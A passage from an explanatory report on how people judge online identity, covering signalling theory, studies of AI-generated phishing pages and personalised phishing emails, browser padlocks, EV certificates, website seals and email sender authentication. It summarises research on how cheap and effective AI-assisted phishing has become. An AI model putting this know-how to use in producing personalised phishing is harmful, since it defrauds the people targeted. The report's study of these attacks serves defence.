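- The stronger applicant goes to school if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though schooling teaches nothing in this model. The requirement separates them only because the same schooling costs one group more than the other.

Judith Donath, then a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, applied the theory to online identity in *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* (1999). *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) summarises the distinction between conventional and handicap signals. A conventional signal, such as a label that people apply to themselves, is reliable only as long as others punish its misuse. A handicap signal takes so many resources to produce that deception isn't worthwhile. Northfield's logo is a conventional signal.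 The law forbids an impostor to use it, but nobody can enforce the law until someone finds the impostor.

The cost condition for a mark can be written down in the same way. Let c be the price of the mark to an impostor, G the gain from a fraud that depends on the mark, and s the chance that the mark survives until the fraud pays. The impostor spends c for certain and collects G with probability s, so the expected profit is sG − c. The mark keeps impostors out only if this is negative:

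c > sG

The figures below are invented.

| Situation | c | G | s | sG | Impostor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied logo | $0 | $2,000 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cheap mark, slow removal | $100 | $2,000 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $900 |
| Cheap mark, quick removal | $100 | $2,000 | 0.04 | $80 | −$20 |
| Expensive mark, slow removal | $1,500 | $2,000 | 0.5 | $1,000 | −$500 |
| Cheap mark, quick removal, bigger fraud | $100 | $50,000 | 0.04 | $2,000 | $1,900 |

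A free mark won't deter an impostor who expects any gain at all. Raising the price to $1,500 stops the $2,000 fraud, but it also shuts out an honest shop to which the mark is worth only $300. Spence's model suggests a better remedy, which is to make the mark easy for honest applicants to get and hard for impostors. An identity check can do this because Northfield Bank already has its registration documents, while an impostor would have to forge or steal them. A flat fee, like the one for a paid social media badge, doesn't do this because honest applicants and impostors pay the same amount.

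Quick removal is less effective than the third row suggests, because some of the gains arrive before the end. In the Indiana experiment, 70% of the successful logins came within the first 12 hours. If a fraud earned money at that pace, an impostor who lost the mark after 12 hours would already have $1,400 of the $2,000. G also covers everyone the impostor reaches with one mark, so it grows with the number of victims, and a price that deters a fraud on one person may not deter the same fraud on a thousand.

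### What AI has made cheaper

Copying a logo already cost nothing, so generative AI could hardly reduce c for the visual marks. It could make other parts of the imitation cheaper, such as building the page, writing fluent text and learning enough about the target to sound like a colleague. The savings differ greatly across these three tasks.

#### Fake pages

In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 AI models could imitate the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo. They compared the 28,121 generated pages that displayed properly with 64 phishing kits, ready-made packages of fake pages that criminals already use.

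| Measure | AI-generated pages | Criminals' kits |
|---|---|---|
| Brand's name appears in the text | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Software recognises the brand's logo | 18.2% | 42.2% |
| A detector that matches logos flags the page | 15.5% | 53.1% |

The logo figures are probably too low, because the recognition software most likely fails to recognise the Wells Fargo logo. It found that logo on none of the pages, including all 19 Wells Fargo kits, although the separate detector flagged nine of those kits. Without Wells Fargo, the share rises to roughly a quarter for the AI pages and 60% for the kits, so the AI pages are still well behind.

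The researchers also asked 61 people to compare fake pages side by side with the genuine ones and rate their similarity from 1 (not similar at all) to 5 (nearly identical). The AI pages averaged 2.02, and the best model's pages averaged 3.05. People most often based their ratings on style and layout, followed by missing or broken logos. Victims don't see the genuine page alongside the fake, so a page that scores 2 or 3 could still fool someone working from memory.

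Individual models differed widely from these averages. The best imitator reproduced the logo on 78% to 91% of its pages for the three brands other than Wells Fargo. GPT 5, a newer model from the same company, mostly produced generic login pages and included the brand's name on only 3% to 23% of them. A more capable model therefore does not always imitate brands better, but an impostor can choose the model that does it best. For now, kits that have been around for years are a good substitute for AI.

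#### Fluent text

Fluent writing alone has made surprisingly little difference. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), researchers sent phishing emails that seemed to come from inside a large public university to about 9,000 of its employees. About 10% entered their login details, and the AI-written emails worked about as well as the human-written ones.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an early test of tailored emails. Fully automated emails and emails written by human experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% in the control group. The test had only 101 participants in four groups, so each rate is based on about 25 people.

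In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of email in a much larger field experiment with 7,741 university employees.

| Email | Written by | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People | 4.1% |
| Generic | AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised | AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised | People | 24.2% |

The 10.0% is a share of the emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of those delivered. Measured the same way, it is 10.4%. The first two rows differ by less than half a point, so AI text brought no advantage when every recipient got the same message, and the difference came from the personal details.

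#### Personal details

The experiment also shows how cheap those details have become. Writing 100 personalised emails manually took nearly 12 hours. If the writer's time is worth $20 an hour, each email costs $2.40, compared with about $0.03 for an automated one. Dividing by the click rates gives about $10 per click for the human-written emails and $0.30 for the AI ones. People clicked on the human-written emails much more often, but at that price an impostor could afford to send them only to valuable targets.

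The headline result, that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate, overstates the effect. Only people about whom a web search had found something received personalised emails, and these people also clicked more on generic AI emails. Their click rate on those was 5.6% to 7.6%, depending on how much information was public, compared with 3.2% for everyone else. Among people with some public information, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 over generic AI emails and about 2 over generic human-written ones. Both factors are rough because few of these people received generic emails.

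About 12% of people with little or moderate public information clicked on AI-personalised emails, but only 6.3% of those with the most did, hardly more than clicked on generic emails in the same group. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details. The researchers acknowledge that people with more public information may also be more careful.

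BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, gives reasons to expect a larger effect outside the experiment. The participants had received security training and knew a test was coming, and the researchers used only simple models run on their own computers. However, the researchers counted only clicks, not passwords entered.

Francia and colleagues examined which details persuade people. They had an AI model write eight phishing emails for each of 180 workers, using facts the worker had supplied, and collected 1,436 ratings.

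| Facts available to the model | Average convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a colleague and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Most of the gain in stated clicks came from the first and last additions. The participants knew that every email was fake, so the last column measures what people say they would do. The study included no genuine emails, so it can't measure how well people tell them from fake ones. The trend matters more than the levels, and it fits the field experiment.

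Participants' explanations show where personalisation fails. Several became suspicious when an email got a detail wrong, such as mentioning lesson plans to someone who never writes any. Others noticed stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well". Of the 62 comments about the means of contact, 58 were negative, often because the participant would have expected a phone call or a Microsoft Teams message.

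Personal knowledge used to work as a signal in Spence's sense. A stranger could learn about Dana's current project, but it was rarely worth the effort, so a message that mentioned it probably came from someone who knew her. Now that such an email costs three cents, that inference no longer holds for anything a web search can find. Cheap messages also raise G in the cost condition because an impostor can reach more people with each mark, so a fee that once kept impostors out may no longer do so.

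### Has AI made cues useless?

AI makes spelling mistakes and broken layouts, which reveal carelessness, less useful for spotting fakes. It hardly affects domains and digital signatures, which reveal identity. It is therefore wrong to treat the two kinds of cue as one and conclude that people can no longer tell real from fake.

Generative AI can make signs of carelessness, such as spelling mistakes, less useful for spotting fake messages. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of fake messages and 2% of genuine ones contain spelling mistakes. A mistake then multiplies the odds that a message is fake by 15. If AI cuts the share among fakes to 3%, a mistake multiplies those odds by only 1.5. In this example, correct spelling goes from weak evidence that a message is genuine to almost none. People who learned to look for mistakes may be worse off if clean text reassures them.

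| Cue | What it reveals | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, grammar and tone | The sender's care and skill | Errors now cost almost nothing to remove, though stock phrases still give some emails away |
| Logo and layout | Access to the original design | Little, since copying was already free and criminals' kits still look better on average |
| Your name, job and current project | What the sender knows about you | A large change for public facts |
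| Whether the request fits normal procedure | Whether the sender knows how the organisation works | Less, because procedures are rarely public |
| Domain or digital signature | Who controls the address or the key | Nothing, unless the impostor breaks in |

The fourth row deserves more attention than it gets in public advice. Francia and colleagues' participants made 161 comments about what an email asked them to do, and 123 of these described the request as a reason for suspicion. Some participants pointed out that their employer never asks for such things by email. Similarly, nearly everyone in the Carleton study rejected the page that asked for a card number. An employer or bank can make such requests a stronger warning sign by never asking for passwords in messages, but the sign weakens if the organisation breaks its own rule.

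Identity cues are weak because of how people use them. Czybik and colleagues sent their emails from credible-looking domains that did not belong to the university, and the students in the Indiana experiment could see an address from outside their university. In both cases, reading the domain correctly would have exposed the fake without any need to judge the writing, and AI has not changed that.

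## Did padlocks, company-name certificates and website seals protect users?

Because few people read web addresses correctly, browser makers and private certifiers tried to show the results of identity checks with marks that anyone could recognise at a glance. Browsers displayed a padlock for encrypted connections and, for some sites, the name of the company behind them. Certifiers sold seals for websites to display on their pages. In real-world use, company names barely changed users' behaviour. People said they trusted sites with padlocks more, but impostors could get a padlock as easily as banks could.

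### What a padlock and a company name certify

A padlock means that the browser has an encrypted connection to the domain in the address bar. It depends on a certificate, which a website gets and uses in four steps:

1. The owner creates a secret key and a matching public key, then applies to a certificate authority, an organisation whose signature browsers accept.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking for a particular file to appear on the site.
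3. The authority signs a certificate that links the domain to the public key.
4. When someone visits, the browser checks the signature and the domain, and the site proves that it holds the secret key.

The encryption stops anyone else on the network, such as whoever runs a café's wifi, from reading or changing what the visitor and the site send each other. But nobody checks who the applicant is, so the impostor behind Dana's fake bank page could complete all four steps without lying.

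For an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, the authority also confirms which legal entity, usually a registered company, owns the domain. This takes days or weeks and costs more. Browsers used to show the entity's name and country beside the address, so Dana could in theory have noticed that Northfield Bank's name was missing.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes several weaknesses in EV certificates. A company's legal name may not match its brand, so the personal finance site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc." One researcher obtained an EV certificate for a company called "Identity Verified". Another obtained one for "Stripe, Inc", a company he had registered in a different US state from the payments company Stripe. Both certificates gave the company's real name, but the second was misleading because two companies can share a name.

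Early tests of the company name were small. In one, the name did not help 27 people detect two kinds of phishing, even after they had learned what it meant. In another, none of the 28 participants noticed the name in Firefox. Half noticed a more prominent design, but only a few seemed to use it when making decisions.

### Hiding the company name from Chrome users

Thompson and his co-authors worked at Google, which makes the Chrome browser, so they could test the effect of the company name during people's ordinary browsing. From 15 to 28 January 2019, Chrome hid the name from a random 1% of users and kept it for another 1%, with millions of people in each group. The first group saw only an ordinary padlock on sites with EV certificates.

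Hiding the company name simulates a visit to a perfect copy of a bank's site that lacks the bank's EV certificate. If people relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have left sooner, submitted fewer forms or hesitated to use a saved credit card. The table shows what people did on sites with EV certificates.

| Behaviour | Name shown | Name hidden | 95% confidence interval for the difference, in points |
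|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% | −0.30 to +0.37 |
| Used a saved card when Chrome offered it | 55.52% | 55.91% | −1.21 to +1.99 |
| Ended the visit by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.15 to +0.03 |
| Started a download, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% | −1.05 to +0.38 |
| Opened the site information panel, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.24 to −0.22 |

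The form result is precise. At the lower end of its interval, hiding the name would have prevented 0.30 of every 43.45 submissions, or about one in 145, compared with about one in 46 for saved cards. The download result is much weaker evidence of no effect, because its interval includes a drop of more than a quarter. The form count covers every kind of form, including search boxes, so a somewhat larger change in logins could go unnoticed.

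Over the two weeks, 4.65% of the people who could see the company name opened the site information panel, which appears when someone clicks the mark beside the address, compared with 0.45% of those who couldn't. However, the two groups used the panel's functions about equally often per page visit. The name may have made people curious, or they may have clicked it by accident because it was large.

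The researchers also looked at the 20 EV sites that Chrome users visited most. On five of them, people who couldn't see the company name made fewer visits, a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about one such result. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference remained significant on only one site, where people who couldn't see the name made 14.31 visits each, compared with 18.57 for those who could. The researchers did not adjust for how much each person browsed, so a difference in browsing between the groups could explain these results.

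The experiment used only genuine sites, which made it safe, because removing a reassuring mark from them should at worst make people more careful. But because every site had its correct address, the experiment could not show whether a missing company name might prompt someone on a copy of PayPal at an obviously wrong address to look at the address and notice the fraud. It also could not detect people who became warier in ways that Chrome did not record, such as entering a throwaway password.

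### What people noticed in surveys

The same team ran surveys to test situations that it could not create in a live browser. One survey showed 592 Americans a PayPal login page and 650 Britons an HSBC one. The company name appeared beside the address with the correct country code, no code, or the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The team wanted to know whether people would notice the right company name with the wrong country.

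Across the five versions, 56% to 68% of Americans and 44% to 56% of Britons said they would feel very comfortable logging in, with no statistically reliable differences between versions. At most 8% of any group remarked on the country code. Only about 1% of each group mentioned the EV certificate as a reason for feeling comfortable, while 16% to 35% mentioned https or the padlock. The fake Stripe would have been even harder to spot, because it was in the same country as the real one.

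A second survey, with 595 people, compared two designs in Apple's Safari browser, one showing the company's name and one showing only the domain in green. Again, people's comfort did not differ reliably between the two.

The team also showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at `accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com` and asked them to identify the website. 85% answered Google, and only 13% went by the address. Six new ways of displaying the address did not reliably change how comfortable people felt about logging in, and domain highlighting had also failed in earlier tests. One participant felt very comfortable because the address looked the way a Google address should.

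All three surveys asked participants how comfortable they would feel logging in to a website shown in a picture. The researchers regard the results as upper bounds on the effect of the marks, because the surveys prompted participants to think about whether they would log in, which people rarely do while browsing.

Thompson and colleagues concluded that browsers should not rely on people to notice a reassuring mark or its absence. They recommended active warnings that interrupt people when something is suspicious, such as a domain that closely resembles a popular one. Their own experiments support the conclusion about marks, but they based the recommendation for warnings on earlier research, in which more people turned back when shown redesigned full-page warnings.

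### Does https make phishing more effective?

A missing company name did not put people off, but a padlock on a fake site might still reassure them. Ma, Reynolds and colleagues tested this in March 2018 with a simulated phishing attack on 266 staff of a university IT organisation, reported in *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*.

The email appeared to come from the university's main IT office. It warned recipients that their device might have been compromised and that the campus network would ban it unless they logged in. The link led to a copy of the university's login page at `illinois-abuse.com`, a domain the university did not own. A random half of the staff received an http link, and the other half received an https link. The researchers excluded 19 people whose behaviour suggested that they were suspicious or playing with the site.

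| | Http link | Https link |
|---|---|---|
| People emailed | 122 | 125 |
| Recorded as opening the email | 75 | 65 |
| Clicked the link | 45 | 47 |
| Entered a username and password | 25 | 32 |
| Clicks as a share of people who opened the email | 60.0% | 72.3% |
| Clicks as a share of everyone emailed | 36.9% | 37.6% |
| Passwords as a share of people who clicked | 55.6% | 68.1% |
| Passwords as a share of everyone emailed | 20.5% | 25.6% |

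Among people recorded as opening the email, 72% of the https group clicked, compared with 60% of the other group. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Almost the same number of people clicked in each group, and most of the difference arose because fewer people in the https group were recorded as opening the email. The researchers could count an email as opened only if it loaded a logo image, which they acknowledge some email programs don't do. As a share of everyone who received the email, the click rates differ by less than one point.

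The password result is a little more suggestive. The paper's abstract gives the https figure as 58.0%, but the counts behind it (32 of 47) give 68%. Either way, the difference is not significant (p = 0.31). Among everyone emailed, the gap is about five percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly ten, so the experiment is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

The participants worked in IT and scored higher than a reference group on some measures of security habits, so https might reassure other people more. Of the ten deceived participants who filled in a survey afterwards, six said the site or message had looked legitimate, and only three mentioned the web address or the sender's email address. Appearance again seems to have mattered more than the security indicator.

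### How an accurate mark misleads

The padlock on a phishing page is accurate, but it misleads people who think that it covers more than the connection. For *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, also of Google, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users about what the padlock means. Participants could choose several answers:

- 74% chose "the website is secure".
- 70% chose "the connection to the website is secure".
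- 51% chose "it is safe to enter data on this web site".

Only 11% chose the secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% chose it along with other promises, and 30% did not choose it. The widely quoted 11% is a strict measure, because a person who ticked both of the first two answers counts as mistaken, and "the website is secure" is vague enough to mean almost the same thing. The 51% who thought it was safe to enter data, as Dana would have, are a better measure of the danger.

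In *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, Carroll reports an even lower figure, 5%, for adults in the UK. Redesigning the icon did not solve the problem either. In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues tested forty icons and proposed three indicators. Chrome redesigned its padlock in 2016, but the 11% figure comes from a survey several years later.

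The padlock also became less informative as encryption spread. In 2013 only 14% of the million most popular websites supported https, but by 2023 Chrome on Windows was loading over 95% of pages that way, according to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). Criminals adopted https too. When https phishing was still fairly new, the security company PhishLabs found that nearly three-quarters of the https phishing sites imitating two heavily targeted brands were on domains that criminals had registered. By early 2021, 82.7% of phishing attacks used certificates, according to a PhishLabs figure that von Zezschwitz and colleagues quoted when they presented their survey.

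These figures allow a rough estimate of what the padlock was worth as evidence:

- Seeing a padlock multiplied the odds that a page was genuine by about 95/82.7, or 1.15.
- Seeing no padlock multiplied the odds that a page was fake by about 17.3/5, or 3.5.

The estimate mixes page loads with phishing attacks and figures from different years, so only the contrast matters. A missing padlock was then a useful sign of danger, although a visible one meant very little. By 2023, nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS, according to a Chromium Blog post, so even a missing padlock no longer helped much to identify impostors.

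Some websites made matters worse by putting pictures of padlocks on their own pages. The security writer Troy Hunt objected because only the browser's padlock reflects an independent check. Any site, even one without encryption, can display a picture of a padlock.

### Replacing the padlock

In the same survey, von Zezschwitz and colleagues tested the effect of removing the padlock. Participants saw a picture of an unfamiliar online plant shop and imagined they were about to order from it. The browser's address bar showed a padlock, a "tune" icon that looks like a set of sliders, or no icon.

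| | Padlock | Tune icon | No icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would probably continue with the order | 74% | 53% | 50% |
| Mentioned the padlock or its absence | 44% | 23% | 26% |
| Would continue, among those who mentioned it | 89% | 21% | 17% |
| Same people, after seeing the site information panel | 94% | 78% | 78% |

Removing the padlock reduced orders by about 24 for every 100 people, almost entirely because of the minority who noticed it was missing. Their strong reaction doesn't show that the padlock protected people, because the survey included no fake shop. It measured how much people said they trusted a shop, not whether they could tell a real shop from a fake one.

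The last row raises a similar doubt. Seeing the panel reassured people who had missed the padlock, and the researchers suggest that browsers should make the panel easier to find. But the panel showed that the connection was secure, and it would show the same on most phishing sites.

The 24-point drop seems to conflict with the Chrome experiment, in which hiding a mark changed almost nothing, but the two studies tested different marks in different circumstances. The survey asked people to assess the shop's trustworthiness before they answered, whereas Chrome's users were busy with something else. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues expect people to think about the padlock less in real browsing. They also cite a 2007 laboratory study in which every participant entered a banking password even though the padlock and https had disappeared.

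Chrome replaced the padlock with the tune icon in September 2023 and removed it on iPhones, where tapping the padlock did nothing. In an earlier Google trial, users who got the change opened the site controls more often and did not seem confused. The Chromium Blog post gives no figures for passwords entered on fake sites, so the trial shows that the change did no obvious harm but not that it protected anyone.

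Chrome had meanwhile begun to warn users about sites without https instead of marking sites that had it. In Chromium Blog's *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016), Google announced that it would label http pages "non-secure" if they collected passwords or card numbers, as a step towards labelling all http pages. The latest step came in October 2026, when Chrome began asking all users for permission by default before opening an insecure connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). A year earlier, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) had specified in *HTTPS by default* that this would apply to a user's first visit to any public site without https. Google says most people will rarely see the warning (Oberoi, 2026, *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*).

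The warning would not have appeared on Dana's fake bank page, which used https.

In Firefox 149, released in March 2026, Mozilla merged the panels behind the padlock and a separate privacy shield. The address bar now shows a single shield, with a tick inside it on encrypted sites and a red slash and the words "Not Secure" on unencrypted ones. The shield with a tick may suggest broader protection than the padlock did, and it also appears on encrypted phishing sites.

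Combining the two icons also created a new kind of error. When a user turned off tracking protection on an unencrypted site, the shield lost its red slash, which made the site look more trustworthy, according to dholbert's bug report *http-only "Not Secure" shield loses its red slash*. Mozilla fixed the error in version 149.

### Which websites sought privacy seals?

A website seal is a certifier's badge displayed on a site, often beside a registration form or checkout. Two well-known schemes in the 2000s were TRUSTe, which certified privacy practices, and BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau. An impostor can copy a seal as easily as a logo, but genuine seals also had a weakness.

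A seal is useful evidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. The opposite can happen because a site with a bad reputation, or none, has more to gain from a seal than a famous shop does. If the certifier checks little, such sites will be over-represented among its customers, a problem known as adverse selection.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this on about half a million popular websites. It used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically, to find out which were trustworthy. The software gave each site's web forms a separate email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each program it found on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

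| Scheme | Popular sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy sites among those without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 39 to 1 overall, but about 17 to 1 if it had the seal. The result held when Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and also among sites with web forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

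The mix of sites that TRUSTe certified seems to have worsened over time. None of the 28 sites certified by January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 1.8% of those on TRUSTe's list in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had test results only for the end of the period, so he assumed that sites had not changed their behaviour. The 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4% for popular certified sites, probably because it covers TRUSTe's whole list.

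TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion and called its own procedures rigorous, noting that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a certifier that turns away 12% of applicants will still end up with a high share of bad sites if enough of them apply.

A fairer objection is that Edelman measured something TRUSTe had not promised. Its rules dealt mainly with whether a site published a privacy policy and followed it. The policy of one certified site, maxmoolah.com, allowed it to share visitors' email addresses, and a tester who gave the site one address received 485 emails a week. Like the padlock on a phishing page, the seal was accurate but misleading to anyone who took it as a sign of good conduct. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory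 board.

The two schemes charged similar fees, up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine, but differed mainly in how they checked applicants. BBBOnLine required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied largely on their own statements. TRUSTe also did little enforcement. By its own reports, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none had led it to require a change or revoke a seal. Its fees came from the companies it was supposed to police.

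BBBOnLine's better result fits the view that checking applicants separates good sites from bad ones more effectively than charging them a fee. The evidence is weak because it depends on only three untrustworthy sites and the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the published estimate is in the opposite direction. Strict checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote his paper, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

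### Higher sales are not greater safety

Websites kept paying for seals, which suggests that seals were good for business. Edelman cites a TRUSTe case study in which the property website Realty Tracker reported more registrations after it displayed the seal. Edelman also cites research on price comparison sites that found sellers with seals could charge more without losing customers. Neither is strong evidence that the seals caused these results, because TRUSTe used the case study to recruit customers, and sellers with seals may differ from others in ways that shoppers can see.

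A shop could test whether a seal increases orders by showing it to a random half of its visitors. Hundreds of companies renewed their certification every year, which Edelman takes as a sign that they found it worth the price. He also explains how a seal can stay profitable even if it isn't informative. Some shoppers may never learn that it means little, and others may judge it by the respectable companies that joined first.

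But a randomised test of this kind measures sales, and a dishonest shop that ran the same test could expect a similar gain. The fake Wells Fargo page in Tsow and Jakobsson's experiment had gained trust from a seal and encryption. Extra orders protect shoppers only if they go to honest shops more than to dishonest ones. On Edelman's figures, 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

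## Do sender warnings and verified logos in email reduce clicks?

Warnings on suspicious emails can cut clicks by more than half, but the effect depends heavily on where the warning appears and what it says. The available figures on verified logos come from companies that sell the certificates or related services, and they measure opinions and email opens, not clicks. Both warnings and logos depend on mail servers checking the sender's domain.

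### How mail servers check a sender

Email senders can claim any name because SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), the standard mail servers use to pass messages on, has no built-in way to check it. Every message has two sender addresses, an "envelope" address that mail servers use for delivery and another that the reader sees along with a name. In *Understanding the Viability of Gmail's Origin Indicator for Identifying the Sender*, Liu, Sun and colleagues describe a message with the envelope address `server@chasesupport.com` that shows the reader "Chase Bank" and `alerts@chase.com`. The sender fills in both addresses, so an impostor with a mail server can write anything in either.

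Hu and Wang (2018), in *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, describe three later standards that let the receiving server check the domain against records its owner has published:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. The receiving server checks whether the message came from a server on the list for the envelope domain.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature that the sending server adds. The receiving server fetches the signing domain's public key and checks that the signature fits the message.
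- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) links these checks to the address that the reader sees. It requires a domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the visible one. The owner also publishes a policy for failures, which is "none", "quarantine" (treat with caution) or "reject".

Suppose Northfield Bank owns the invented domain `northfield.example` and emails Dana an alert:

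1. The bank's server puts `northfield.example` in both address fields and signs the message.
2. Dana's mail service finds the server on the bank's list, so SPF passes.
3. It fetches the bank's public key and the signature fits, so DKIM passes.
4. It compares the domain that passed with the one Dana will see. They match, so DMARC passes.

The table compares this alert with two messages from an impostor, who has set up SPF and DKIM correctly for its own domains.

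| Message | Address Dana sees | Domain that passes SPF and DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alert | `alerts@northfield.example` | `northfield.example` | Passes |
| Forged address | `alerts@northfield.example` | `bulkmail.example` | Fails |
| Lookalike address | `alerts@northfield-alerts.example` | `northfield-alerts.example` | Passes |

The forged message passes both SPF and DKIM, and only the comparison in step 4 exposes it. The lookalike message passes every check because the impostor owns `northfield-alerts.example`. Those results are accurate, but like the padlock on Dana's fake bank page, they apply to the impostor's own domain. *What is BIMI and how is it supposed to help with Phishing* (Ullrich, 2022) also says that SPF and DKIM do nothing against lookalike domains.

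### Why forged emails still reach people

A mail service that rejected every message failing these checks would lose genuine mail. If Dana's old university address forwards the bank's messages to her current one, they arrive from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list. A mailing list that adds a footer changes the message, so the signature no longer matches. The DMARC policy is therefore a request. The Internet Engineering Task Force's official specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, describes it as the owner's preference, which the receiving service can take into account.

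Many domain owners published no policy on how receivers should handle mail that fails authentication. In January 2018, Hu and Wang found a valid DMARC record on only 5.1% of the million most popular domains, and a request to reject failing mail on only 0.6%. They also sent forged messages to accounts they had opened at 35 popular mail services, and under some conditions 34 of the services delivered a forgery to the inbox. These figures are out of date, since Google, Yahoo and others have begun to require authentication from bulk senders.

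A new version of the DMARC standard came out on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). It lets domain owners set a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist, so Northfield could ask receivers to reject mail from an invented `refunds.northfield.example`. The policy covers only the bank's own domain, so it doesn't stop an impostor who uses a lookalike domain.

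### Telling readers that a sender is unverified

When a mail service can't tell a forgery from a forwarded message, it can deliver the message with a warning. To test whether this helps, Hu and Wang recruited 488 Yahoo Mail users on Mechanical Turk for what looked like a survey about email habits. Ten days later, they sent a phishing email to the 355 people whose email settings allowed the researchers to see whether they had opened it. The email appeared to come from Mechanical Turk's technical support, at the real address `support@mturk.com`. One group's copy included a text warning of the kind that some mail services used for unverified senders.

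| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 243 | 245 |
| Received the phishing email | 176 | 179 |
| Opened it | 94 | 86 |
| Clicked the link | 46 | 32 |
| Clicks as a share of people who opened it | 48.9% | 37.2% |
| Clicks as a share of everyone who received it | 26.1% | 17.9% |

Neither difference is statistically reliable. Among people who opened the email, the gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 14 (p = 0.13). Among all recipients, it is 8 points, with a margin of about 9. These results are compatible with no effect and with a large one. Clicks were lower with the warning in every age, sex and education group, but these groups are the same 180 people divided in different ways, so the pattern adds little evidence that the warning works.

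Hu and Wang prefer the first comparison because people who never opened the email couldn't have seen the warning. That comparison is fair only if the warning didn't affect who opened the email. But the researchers put the warning in the body of the email, and many inboxes preview a message's first words, so it may have discouraged some people from opening the email. Comparing all recipients avoids this problem because it keeps the original groups intact.

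Some mail services made forgeries look more convincing. When Hu and Wang forged the address of someone in the recipient's contacts, 25 of the 35 services showed the contact's photo, name card or earlier messages beside the forgery. The Czech service Seznam put a green checkmark on a forged address and called it a "trusted address". After hearing from the researchers, Gmail stopped showing profile photos on unverified messages in its mobile app.

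Gmail also has a more neutral mark. If the envelope domain differs from the visible one, Gmail may show the envelope domain after the word "via", as in "chase.com via chasesupport.com". Liu and colleagues tested this mark in a copy of Gmail with 180 people, who thought they were helping to evaluate its interface. Everyone read the same email from `alerts@chase.com`, either with no "via" or with "via" and one of two domains.

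| | No "via" | via chasesupport.com | via r1xaz.xyz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would click the button in the email | 65% | 65% | 58% |
| Very confident that they knew the sender's address | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Recalled seeing "via" when asked | – | 95% | 83% |
| Thought chase.com had used the other domain to send the email | – | 73% | 53% |

Most people noticed the mark, but it made no reliable difference to what they said they would do. Half of those who saw it said they didn't know what it meant. Only 17 of the 120 mentioned the extra domain when explaining how they identified the sender. With 60 people per group and a single email, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and it measured intentions rather than real clicks.

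The domain after "via" also changed what people thought the mark meant. Sixteen of the 60 people who saw `chasesupport.com` took it for part of the bank, and two thought the mark showed that the email was safe. Thirteen of the 60 who saw `r1xaz.xyz` recognised a possible scam, but only when the researchers asked them to explain the mark. A real impostor would choose the domain, and so can use the mark to make an email seem trustworthy.

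Making the sender's details easier to see may not help much either. In *Presenting Suspicious Details in User-Facing E-mail Headers Does Not Improve Phishing Detection*, Zheng and Becker showed some people only the sender's and recipient's details, without the persuasive text. Fewer than 30% of participants detected most of the phishing emails, whichever part they saw.

### Putting the warning at the link

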